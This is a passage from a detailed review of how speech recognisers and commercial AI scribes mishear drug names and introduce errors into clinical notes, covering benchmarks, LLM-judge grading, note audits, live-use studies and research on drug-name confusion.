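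Behling tested four set-ups on two public collections. The first was 543 utterances of accented English full of drug names, from the Indian company Eka Care. The second was the doctors' side of PriMock57, a set of 57 mock British consultations.

| Recogniser | Eka: WER | Eka: medical-WER | PriMock57: WER | PriMock57: medical-WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
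| Moonshine base, compressed | 24.1% | 34.4% | 22.7% | 26.9% |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

MedASR, which Google trained on doctors' dictation, has more than twice Whisper's WER on the consultations but about the same medical-WER. It transcribes conversation poorly in general but recognises medical terms about as well as the other models, a difference that WER alone doesn't show.

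A fixed list also has gaps. Behling checked the list against British Columbia's public drug plan, which was not used to build it, and found that it contained 78.6% of the plan's generic names, excluding abbreviations and cut-off entries. The metric would miss errors in the names of the other drugs. Behling's company sells a medical dictation product and uses the metric to evaluate it.

Researchers disagree on whether medical terms are harder to transcribe than other words, partly because the result depends heavily on which list of medical terms they use. In Behling's results for PriMock57, all but one of the recognisers have a higher error rate on medical terms than overall. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* used a Google service to identify medical concepts, and reported average error rates on the same consultations of 10.1% for medical concepts and 13.4% overall. The two studies also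 tested different recognisers, which explains some of the difference.

Measuring medical concepts separately did expose a large gap between accents. Six recognisers transcribed 191 mock consultations, and their average error rates were:

| Speakers | Consultations | WER | Error rate on medical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 25 | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| British | 57 | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| American | 109 | 8.7% | 4.5% |

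The recognisers' word error rate was about twice as high on the Nigerian consultations as on the American ones, and they made more than five times as many errors on medical concepts. But these averages count harmless and dangerous substitutions equally, so the size of the difference in patient risk is unknown.

One system can also have a much lower WER than another without being much more accurate on medical terms. Nix and colleagues tested recognisers on 499 short English dictations built around specialised terms. OpenAI's offline system had a WER of 12.8% and got 81.0% of the medical terms right. Corti's Symphony had a WER of 2.1% but got 81.8% right, a difference in term accuracy well within the margin of error. Much of the gap in WER probably comes from formatting, since the correct transcripts used standard forms for numbers and units, and the speakers dictated punctuation that the software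 had to turn into symbols.

### Scores for drug names alone

A few recent benchmarks report drug names separately. Omi, a company that is building an AI scribe, compared 42 recognisers on 55 of the PriMock57 consultations. Five of the results in Omi's *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue* show how little the overall WER reveals about drug names:

| Recogniser | WER | Error rate on medical terms | Error rate on drug names |
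|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8.35% | 2.65% | 3.1% |
| Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 9.03% | 5.20% | 15.5% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 9.05% | 4.53% | 9.7% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 9.35% | 7.25% | 22.0% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 9.72% | 3.86% | 4.3% |

The five recognisers' word error rates (WERs) are within 1.4 percentage points of one another, but the highest error rate on drug names is seven times the lowest. The recogniser with the highest WER has the second-lowest error rate on drug names. Omi reports that MedASR has an error rate of 49.7% on medical terms, twice Behling's figure for the same collection. The two results can't be compared directly, because Omi used a different test set-up and a different list of only 179 terms.

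Drug names also raised error rates in speech that mixes two languages. In *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition*, the recogniser got 32.3% of characters wrong in utterances that named a drug, against 23.4% in all utterances. Correction with a dictionary and a language model brought both figures down to about 8%. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier research, lists metoprolol succinate, a heart drug, as a name that recognisers almost never got right.

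Appen, a company that supplies data for training AI, went further and graded errors by consequence. For its *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026), seven recognisers transcribed 1,413 real dictations by doctors, mostly recorded over the telephone. Amazon's medical recogniser came sixth for medical terms overall, with 76.7% correct, but first for medications, with 83.0%. A hospital that cared most about drug names would therefore choose a system that ranked near the bottom overall.

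Appen then sorted 6,425 near-misses, errors that resembled the correct term, into five levels of harm. It rated 191 potentially fatal and 1,027 serious, together 19% of the total. Two recognisers turned Toradol, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, into tramadol, an opioid. Three turned 10 units of Lantus into 18. Metrics that give partial credit for similar spelling would score many of these errors as nearly correct.

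All seven also transcribed "hyponatremia" (too little sodium in the blood) as "hypernatremia" (too much). Karbalaie and colleagues propose finding doubtful words by checking where recognisers disagree, but that can't catch an error they all make.

### A language model as the rater

Another way to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones is to use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Ellis and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct and machine-written versions of each conversation and asked for a rating from 0 to 2, with reasons.

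They didn't write the final instructions by hand. An optimisation program called GEPA tried a prompt on small batches of examples, had the model analyse its own wrong answers, generated revised prompts and kept the ones that did best. It used 218 of the 298 examples for this and 30 more to choose between candidates, which left 50 for the final test. Each answer earned points according to a cost matrix:

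| Doctors' rating | Judge answers 0 | Judge answers 1 | Judge answers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no impact) | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| 1 (minimal impact) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (significant impact) | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The matrix's largest penalty, −1.2, is for calling a severe error harmless, but the penalty for the opposite mistake is almost as large. If an error is equally likely to be harmless (0) or severe (2), the judge earns an average of 0.35 points by answering 1 ("minimal"), 0.25 by answering 2, and nothing by answering 0. The matrix therefore rewards the judge for calling a possibly severe error minimal. A hospital that wanted to see every possibly severe error would need a much heavier penalty for missing one.

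On the 50 test cases, the judge matched the doctors' final rating 90% of the time (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%), with a kappa of 0.816 (0.649 to 0.933). The doctors' first ratings matched the final ones 94% and 80% of the time, but the doctors had an advantage because they had settled the final ratings themselves.

The scores that Ellis and colleagues give for each rating imply that the test cases included 31 harmless errors, 6 minimal ones and only 13 severe ones. The judge identified 11 of the severe errors. In their first ratings, the doctors had identified 11 and 8. With so few severe errors, the judge's true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

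The result also depends on the model behind the judge. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average kappa of 0.79 over five runs, GPT-5 had 0.46 and a small Llama model had 0.14. GEPA had tuned the instructions for Gemini, so the comparison favours Gemini. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and anyone who changes the model would need to test the judge again.

Some rules in the final instructions are questionable. They class a change from 10 mg to 100 mg as severe, but a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as minor. That may be reasonable for eye drops after cataract surgery, but it could be dangerous for a drug with a narrow safe range. They also class a change from "two days" to "two weeks" as minor, so the judge might also rate as minor the error Jiang and colleagues found, in which two hours of intense pain became two days.

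Every test case was something a patient said, so the study can't show whether the judge would detect a wrong drug in a doctor's instructions. Like WER, the judge needs a correct transcript for comparison. Checking a whole note for omissions is a different task.

### From a noisy room to an unsafe note

Clinicians who use an AI scribe usually read the note, not the transcript, and the language model that writes the note might correct a transcription error or make it worse. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how background noise in their 272 simulated consultations affected the notes. GPT-5.2 broke each correct transcript into separate facts, and doctors corrected the list. The same model then compared every machine-written note with the list and scored the note from 1 to 5. Jiang and colleagues counted a note as unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, which meant it had at least one error that could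 plausibly put the patient at risk, such as a missed warning sign or a wrong number.

Even without added noise, 37 of the 272 notes (13.6%) were unsafe. Steady background noise like that in offices, cafeterias and traffic raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points, or about seven extra errors per thousand words, but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. Someone monitoring only the recogniser's WER would probably not have noticed a problem.

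Doctors checked the list of facts, but GPT-5.2 classified which notes were unsafe, so the size of the increase depends on its classifications. The consultations also followed a medical exam format, which includes more warning signs than an ordinary appointment, so a random error is more likely to affect something important.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a safeguard for the noisiest recordings. The language model had to support each safety-critical statement in its note with an exact quotation from the transcript, and the software deleted statements without one. This reduced the number of unsafe notes, but it can't remove errors that the recogniser put into the transcript. For example, noise caused the recogniser to add "I take Metformin" to the transcript of the patient with the aching ankle, and the safeguard would accept those words as support for a statement that the patient takes Metformin.

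## Audits of notes written by AI scribes

Jiang and colleagues scored notes from a scribe they assembled themselves. Other researchers have audited commercial products by comparing finished notes with what the doctor and patient said. Some found a serious error in about one note in 20, while others found at least one error in most notes. The products differ, but much of this gap comes from who checks the notes and how strictly.

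### Three products and 142 consultations

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. Fifty-seven of the consultations were mock British consultations from PriMock57, 45 were simulated American appointments, and they wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C worked from recordings, while scribe A worked from transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, which made up half of the total.

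They counted errors in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. In 11 of these passes it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model discarded the candidates it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. Both rejected 4,663 candidates and both kept 423.
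4. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 candidates on which they disagreed, and kept 195.

That left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Fox and colleagues didn't merge duplicates, so an error found in three passes counts as three findings. They estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, though a cruder grouping method gives 352 to 529. Duplicates don't affect the share of notes with at least one error.

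Scribe A had errors in 21.3% of its notes, Scribe B in 40.4% and Scribe C in 42.3%. This is consistent with speech recognition adding errors, since Scribe A did not process audio, but the products also differ in other ways. Error rates also varied by type of consultation. The scribes made errors in 43.4% of notes on the mock British consultations, but in only 18.3% of notes on the 30 scenarios that Fox and colleagues had filled with details scribes tend to get wrong. The overall figure of 31.3% therefore depends on the mix of consultations.

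The share of notes with an error also depends on what information the scribes had. None of them had a patient record, and they often invented missing details. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would usually have the patient's name and the date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

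### Doctors' checks of the findings

A doctor who co-wrote the paper reviewed 21 verified findings mixed with nine candidates that the panel of models had rejected, without knowing which were which. The doctor upheld 20 of the 21. A second clinician, who had no other part in the study, reviewed a different set and upheld all 12 verified findings in it. So few of the 618 findings seem to be false alarms.

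But the two clinicians also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates to be genuine errors. These 13 came from a group of 1,697 that the panel had rated highly important but rejected. If even half of that group are genuine, the panel rejected more real and important findings than the 618 it kept.

The clinicians may also have tended to agree with whatever they saw. Between them they rejected one item out of 46, and nobody had planted false errors to test them. The first doctor was shown ten omissions that the panel had rejected, agreed with eight of the rejections and gave no verdict on the other two.

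### Allergies and medication

When Fox and colleagues grouped similar findings, the largest group concerned allergies and medication lists. It contained 111 findings, or about 47 distinct errors, from 33 consultations and all three products. That is roughly one error for every 12 notes. Some are omissions. In one consultation the patient answered a question about allergies, and the note recorded a new prescription but no allergy status. Others put something false in the record:

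| In the consultation | In the note | Scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug | C |
| Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin | Cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth | C |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | B |
| An inaudible answer to a question about allergies | A definite aspirin allergy | B |

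All four entries would look normal to someone who had not been in the room, but some are more dangerous than others. The paracetamol error cuts the maximum daily dose from 4 g to 2 g, which might leave a patient in more pain than necessary. Cetirizine is fairly safe, so the main effect of that swap might be that the patient's skin goes untreated. The invented allergy is much worse because the patient had chest pain. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it.

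Medication errors also appeared in other groups. One doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescribed. A patient with diabetes recalled an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of about 7.7%, but Scribe B recorded 7.0%, which makes the diabetes look better controlled than it was.

The census can't show how often scribes write down the wrong drug. None of the 11 targeted passes searched for wrong drug names, because Fox and colleagues had no drug database to check names against. The swaps in the table turned up in passes for other errors, and a dedicated search might have found more. A separate pass searched for wrong doses and measurements, and the panel verified 37 of the 115 candidates it found (32.2%). This was a higher share than for any other type of error, probably because it is clear whether a number matches the transcript.

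### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the reviewers by having Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, under new instructions. Under the original instructions, it had to reject anything that was a normal way of writing notes, a reasonable inference or clinically immaterial, and to reject when in doubt. Under the new ones, it had to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, its settings and the evidence stayed the same.

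| Reviewer | Instructions | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing the audit instructions multiplied the number of verified errors by 8.5. Notes that had mostly been judged clean were now almost all judged faulty. Under the same strict instructions, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

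Neither count is the true one, and each has a drawback for anyone looking for dangerous errors. The strict review probably discards some real ones, as the clinicians' verdicts suggest. The lenient review keeps everything the panel kept but adds many minor complaints about organisation. For example, it verified 88.5% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, up from 4.3%. At an average of 8.9 errors per note, a wrong drug would be one item in a list of about nine, which is another form of dilution.

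Comparing two scribes' published error rates reveals little about which is safer unless the same reviewers applied the same standard to the same consultations. A vendor can lower its rate by changing the standard. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which an automated reviewer flagged an error in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found one in 6.2%. Bergman and colleagues all have ties to the vendor whose scribe they tested.

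Even a shared standard may not show which product is best. Under the strict instructions, the share of candidates verified was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instructions, the ratio was 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A buyer can still run the same procedure on every product it is considering. Fox and colleagues have published their prompts, and the discovery and verification steps cost them about $530 for all 565 notes. They sell evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that notes need checking, though they used none of their own products in the study.

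### Different errors, different denominators

The standard also affects which kinds of error seem most common. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), researchers and junior doctors read aloud to two commercial scribes from scripts based on recordings of 11 real outpatient appointments. The junior doctors then checked the 44 notes and found 127 errors, in 31 of the notes (70%). The products had similar totals, 66 and 61, but omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. In the census by Fox and colleagues, omissions were only 23.1% of findings.

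Scribes may not have become any better at avoiding omissions. The panel of models verified 6.1% of candidate omissions, compared with 24.6% of candidate fabrications, because deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement and the panel was told to reject candidates when in doubt. It also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a doctor might not look there.

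Biro and colleagues, who declare no conflicts of interest, did not grade errors by severity. Their example of an omission is a note of an ear examination that leaves out which ear was examined, and it counts as much as a missing allergy would. Like Kuhn, they think omissions are hard to notice. They suggest that a wrong statement may be easier to find because the reader can see it on the page. That is less likely to help when the error is a wrong drug that looks plausible.

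Asgari and colleagues calculated error rates per sentence, which gives much smaller numbers. They found 191 unsupported sentences in 450 notes, a rate of 1.47%. The average note had about 29 sentences, so this comes to 0.42 unsupported sentences per note, and the same results could be described as "1.47% of sentences" or "up to 42% of notes". They also counted 1,712 omissions, or 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Omissions were less likely than fabrications to be major (16.7% against 44%), but there were so many more of them that major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by 286 to 84.

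All of the paper's authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells a scribe. They conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, based on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. They support this mainly with counts of major errors. With minor omissions included, their two best set-ups left out 3.4 and 2.2 facts per note. Both figures are below four, but different reviewers counted the omissions in the human notes, and the census shows that changing the reviewer can double a count. Clinicians at Tortus who wrote notes from the same kind of transcript fabricated slightly more than the language model and omitted less. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates are out of date.

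### Eleven scribes against human note-takers

Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians write notes from recordings of the same five standardised primary-care visits (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored the notes out of five on each of ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, for a maximum of 50.

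The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). The AI notes fell furthest behind in thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of five, followed by organisation and usefulness. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician lists two visits with accented speech, one with background noise and one in which the patient and clinician wore masks. According to The Hospitalist, the gaps were wider with noise and masks. Contracts prevented Reddy and colleagues from interpreting results for particular vendors. Two of the researchers disclosed that they worked for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the others had nothing to disclose.

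These scores show that people wrote better notes from the recordings, but not necessarily safer ones. A wrong drug could lower a note's accuracy score by up to four points, and perhaps its hallucination score by another four if the rater recognised the error as a hallucination. A long, badly organised note with every drug correct could easily lose more points. Raters may also disagree. Fox and colleagues cite research by Walker and colleagues in which two ratings of the same emergency-department note, using the original version of this scale, correlated at only 0.07. Reddy and colleagues reduced this problem by having six people rate each note.

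Notes written by doctors also contain errors. In a vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same appointments. The census has no human-written notes, so it can't show whether the scribes made more or fewer errors than doctors would have.

### Errors in live use

Scripted appointments with actors are easier to audit than real ones, which are longer and messier. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a scribe in ordinary use at UC Davis Health in California. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians who volunteered for the pilot used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They recorded any errors and scored each from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

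The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Taylor and colleagues describe 337 of the 356 notes (94.7%) as free of significant errors. The other 19 (5.3%) had an error with a severity of 4 or 5, meaning a risk of serious harm. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have had one. Several of the published examples involve medication:

| Severity | Error in the draft note |
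|---|---|
| 2 | Listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's |
| 3 | Stated that the patient was on methadone |
| 3 | Added "increase dose if symptoms improve", contrary to the plan |
| 4 | Added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain |
| 5 | Stated that the patient should continue the current metformin dose |

Taylor and colleagues also combined the ratings into a quality score, which hides some of these errors. Each note starts with four points, one for each type of error, and loses 0.2 points for each level of severity. A note with one error of the highest severity, such as the metformin instruction, scores 3.0, which is better than the 2.8 given to a note with three different types of error, each of severity 2. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the 19 notes with a potentially serious error scored 3 or more out of 4.

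The figure of 94.7% comes from physicians who checked notes on their own patients, typically about four hours after the visit and without a transcript to compare. Only errors they noticed could lower it. If a physician had misread "hydralazine" as "hydroxyzine", the note would have counted as free of significant errors. Most of the physicians also rated fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to, and the notes they skipped may have differed from those they rated. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the much higher error rate in the census, where the reviewers had a transcript and looked for errors 12 times.

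Other reports from live use have the same weakness. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British GPs, including 141 who used AI scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and about half considered the errors minor or insignificant. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians at one American medical group checked random samples of their own notes and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent.

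The errors that doctors remember may be the easiest to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists who used a scribe in Dutch report that it turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor is unlikely to sign a note containing either error. The cardiologists describe the scribe's record of medication as sometimes perfect and sometimes plainly wrong.

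### From draft to patient

An audit of draft notes can't show whether the clinician would have corrected an error before signing. Taylor Anderson, who led a 2025 audit of five scribes, pointed out in an interview published by The Hospitalist that researchers had not studied the edited note that goes into the patient's chart. Fox and colleagues suggest that fluent errors are easy to overlook, but say they did not measure this.

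The audits therefore estimate how often drafts contain errors, but not how many of those errors reach the signed note.

None of these audits followed patients to see whether harm resulted. The staged consultations had no real patients. The physicians at UC Davis rated the harm each error could do if it stayed in the note, but did not record whether anyone acted on the error.

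## Experiments on drug-name confusion

The audit by Fox and colleagues can't show which drug names a scribe is most likely to swap. There is older and much more extensive research on how people confuse drug names. Bruce Lambert, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, has led much of this research since the 1990s, so much of the evidence comes from one group. The research shows that people are more likely to confuse similar names and that listeners tend to hear the name of the more common drug, but these patterns don't explain every swap.

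### Measuring similarity

Lambert, Lin and colleagues (1999), in *Similarity as a Risk Factor in Drug Name Confusion Errors*, collected 1,127 pairs of drug names from reports of mix-ups, then shuffled the same names into 1,127 random pairs. Achromycin, for example, appears with Adriamycin in the first set and with bupivacaine in the second. Because both sets contain the same names, the length or popularity of individual names can't explain much of the difference between the sets.

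They scored every pair with 22 measures of spelling or sound. One of these, the bigram score, splits each name into overlapping pairs of letters:

- hydroxyzine: hy, yd, dr, ro, ox, xy, yz, zi, in, ne
- hydralazine: hy, yd, dr, ra, al, la, az, zi, in, ne

Each name has ten letter pairs, and six of them (hy, yd, dr, zi, in, ne) appear in both. The score is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total for both names:

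Similarity = 2 × 6 / (10 + 10) = 0.6

Identical names score 1, and names with no letter pair in common score 0.

Edit distance counts how many letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Replacing "oxy" with "ala" takes three edits. Long names have room for more edits, so the normalised version divides by the length of the longer name:

Distance = 3 / 11 ≈ 0.27

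Here a lower number means the names are more alike. Other measures first convert the spelling into a rough code for its sound. Soundex, for instance, ignores vowels after the first letter and gives x and z the same digit. It turns hydroxyzine into h3622 and hydralazine into h3642, which are one edit apart.

| Measure | Hydroxyzine and hydralazine | Average confused pair | Average random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
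| Bigram similarity | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Normalised edit distance | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Edits between Soundex codes | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

By all three measures, hydroxyzine and hydralazine are more alike than the average pair that people confuse.

Lambert and colleagues then combined three measures in one formula and tested it on pairs they had not used to fit it. The formula correctly identified 93.7% of the confused pairs (sensitivity) and 95.9% of the random pairs (specificity). A single measure based on groups of three letters did nearly as well, with 92.0% and 93.7%. The risk of confusion rose steeply with similarity. Pairs with a normalised edit distance of 0.5 or less included 812 confused pairs and 12 random ones, while those at 0.9 or more included five confused pairs and 277 random ones.

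Similarity seems to explain almost all of the confusion in these results, partly because of how the study chose its cases. The confused pairs came from reports of errors with names that look or sound alike, so a mix-up between two quite different names would probably not have entered the sample. The study also did not account for how often each mix-up happened or how much harm it did.

### Mostly false alarms

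Half of the name pairs in the study were confusable, whereas two names picked at random from a pharmacy's shelves rarely are. This difference matters a great deal for anyone who wants to use the formula as a warning system.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 drug-name pairs is confusable. Among 100,000 pairs, 100 would be confusable, and the formula would flag 94 of them. It would also flag 4.1% of the other 99,900, or 4,096 pairs. Only about 2% of the 4,190 flagged pairs would be confusable.

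| Share of pairs that are truly confusable | Share of flagged pairs that are truly confusable |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the study | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Lambert and colleagues write that only one in 24 of the names their formula flags will be a false positive, but this holds only when half the pairs are confusable. They acknowledge that the formula would perform poorly at realistic rates of confusable pairs, which they put well below 1 in 10. They therefore recommend that software list candidates and that experts make the decision.

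### Hearing names through noise

Spelling scores do not account for listening, which people and speech recognisers both have to do. In *Auditory Perception of Drug Names*, Lambert, Dickey and colleagues played 197 recorded drug names to 249 people, who repeated each one aloud. The recordings kept only the frequencies that a telephone carries. The names were played at 63, 68 or 73 decibels, against a background of twenty voices talking at 65 decibels. A phonetician transcribed the answers and accepted reasonable differences in pronunciation.

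The task was hard by design, because the researchers wanted many errors to study. Physicians got 16% of the names right when the babble was louder than the name, 37% at the middle level and 50% at the clearest. Over all three levels, the groups compare as follows:

| Group | People | Names repeated correctly | Errors that named another real drug | Of these, share that named a more often prescribed drug |
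|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 62 | 39.1% | 24.0% | 91.9% |
| Physicians | 74 | 34.5% | 14.7% | 90.6% |
| Nurses | 70 | 29.0% | 13.0% | 90.5% |
| Lay people | 43 | 29.5% | 4.8% | 73.6% |

Ten of the 43 lay people heard the names without noise, so their results aren't strictly comparable. The last column leaves out substitutions for which the researchers had no prescribing figures.

Most wrong answers were garbled versions of the name, which a colleague would probably query. The dangerous errors named another real drug. Physicians made 1,408 of these, or 14.7% of their 9,555 errors. (The report's text gives 9.7%, but that is the share of all 14,578 responses.) Pharmacists heard the most names correctly but also named the wrong real drug most often, in 14.6% of all their responses. Someone who knows thousands of drug names has more real names to confuse with the one spoken. O'Kane and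 colleagues saw a similar pattern in Dragon Medical One, the dictation product trained on medical vocabulary.

### The pull of the common name

When physicians substituted one real drug for another, they named the more commonly prescribed drug in 883 of the 975 cases with known prescribing figures (90.6%). On average, the drug they named was prescribed about 186 times as often as the one they had heard. When prescribing rates differed by more than about a thousandfold, they named the more common drug in nearly every substitution.

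Two features of the experiment may exaggerate how often the more common name replaced the rarer one. The researchers deliberately included many rare names, and most of the possible substitutes for a rare drug are more common. They also lacked prescribing figures for 433 of the substitutes. If all of these were rarer than the drug on the recording, the share of substitutions that went to the more common name would fall to 63%, which is still a majority and contradicts the assumption that two similar names are equally likely to replace each other.

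The experiment grew out of a theory of word recognition called the neighbourhood activation model, which Lambert, Lin and colleagues (2005), in *Frequency and Neighborhood Effects on Auditory Perception of Drug Names in Noise*, adapted to drug names. In this theory, a sound activates the right word and also its "neighbours", the words that resemble it. All of them compete, and common words start with an advantage. If s₀ is how well the sound fits the right name, f₀ is how common that name is, and s₁, f₁ and so on are the same quantities for its neighbours, then:

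P(correct) = s₀f₀ / (s₀f₀ + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …)

Suppose an invented name has a fit of 0.5 and its only neighbour has a fit of 0.05. If both drugs are equally common, the chance of hearing the right name is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If the neighbour is 186 times as common, the chance drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 9.3), or 5%, even though the sound fits the right name ten times better.

The calculation is cruder than it looks, because the researchers estimated the fits from tables of which sounds people confuse in one-syllable words, while the average generic drug name has four syllables. Neighbours affected accuracy in the experiments, but less than noise and familiarity did. A statistical model with these factors and several others explained 48% of the variation between names in how often physicians heard them correctly.

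### Do speech recognisers have the same bias?

Julia Scott, a pharmacist and informatics officer at an English hospital trust, expects AI scribes to bring back the mishearings that occurred when doctors gave orders aloud. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*, Scott gives the example of a scribe transcribing "penicillin" as "penicillamine". If speech recognisers behaved like Lambert's listeners, they would be more likely to mistake "penicillamine" for "penicillin" than the reverse, because penicillin is a much more common drug.

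Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect such a bias. It states how to combine the evidence of a sound with what was likely before anyone spoke:

P(rare | sound) / P(common | sound) = [P(sound | rare) / P(sound | common)] × [P(rare) / P(common)]

The rare name is more probable than the common one when the left side exceeds 1. If the rare name is 186 times less common, the last ratio is 1/186, so the sound has to fit the rare name more than 186 times better than the common one. A clear recording can easily provide that much evidence, but a cough over the distinctive syllable may remove most of it.

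Lambert's listeners heard each name alone, whereas a recogniser can also use the rest of the consultation. If talk of itching makes the rare drug 50 times more likely relative to the common one, the sound needs to favour the rare drug by a factor of only about 4. Context can also mislead the recogniser, for example when a patient with high blood pressure also needs something for an itch.

*Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) describes contextual biasing, which developers can use to make a recogniser more likely to output chosen words, without retraining it. A list of drug names would help it recognise a rare drug name instead of substituting an everyday word. But if the list boosts hydroxyzine and hydralazine equally, their relative probabilities stay the same. The list also makes the recogniser more likely to transcribe any unclear sound as a drug name.

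The formula describes older speech recognisers fairly literally, because they had separate components for sound and for likely wording. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that newer systems merge these components into one model, which still learns from its training data which words tend to occur together.

Rare words give speech recognisers trouble. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested three recognisers on audiobook recordings. OWSM missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words of English. Whisper missed 31.8% of the very rare words, and wav2vec 2.0 missed 30.3%, even though it ran without a language model to tell it which words are likely. So a preference for likely wording isn't the only problem. A model may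 also be bad at matching the sound of a word that was rare or absent in its training data. Some of the misses are only different spellings, since a word had to match exactly to count as correct.

Speech recognisers that miss a rare word do not always replace it with a common one. In Borodin and colleagues' tests with synthetic speech, one recogniser wrote "style" for "stile", which fits the theory, but others turned "Phoebe" into the non-word "fuby". Harrington and colleagues cite an earlier test in which "a bit of dessert" became "a bit of Giza", although "Giza" is surely the rarer word.

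Harrington and colleagues' own study of 13 young British men used speech closer to ordinary conversation. Most of the recogniser's substitutions sounded like what the speaker had said, and most changed the meaning. Like the people in Lambert's experiment, the recogniser usually gave an answer even when the input was unclear, writing something for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers couldn't make out.

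Neither team tested drug names or counted how often the wrong word was more common than the right one. The comparison between recognisers and Lambert's listeners is therefore an analogy, supported by recognisers' trouble with rare words but not by any direct test. A simple direct test would be to play both names of many similar pairs through a recogniser, with and without noise, and count the swaps in each direction.

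Whether an error swaps in the rarer or the more common drug affects how easily anyone can find it afterwards. In *TOP-MEDS CERT*, Lambert, Abrams and colleagues (2017) searched a Chicago hospital system's records for cycloserine, a rare drug with a name much like that of cyclosporine. Doctors there prescribed cyclosporine about 1,100 times as often. Of the 16 orders for cycloserine over more than six years, 11 were meant to be for cyclosporine. The two names were next to each other on the ordering screen, so these errors were probably slips in choosing from a menu, which can replace a common drug with a rarer one.

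A reviewer can check sixteen orders quickly. An AI scribe biased towards common names would make the opposite error, writing "cyclosporine" for "cycloserine", and its mistakes would be hard to find among more than 17,000 correct entries for cyclosporine.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

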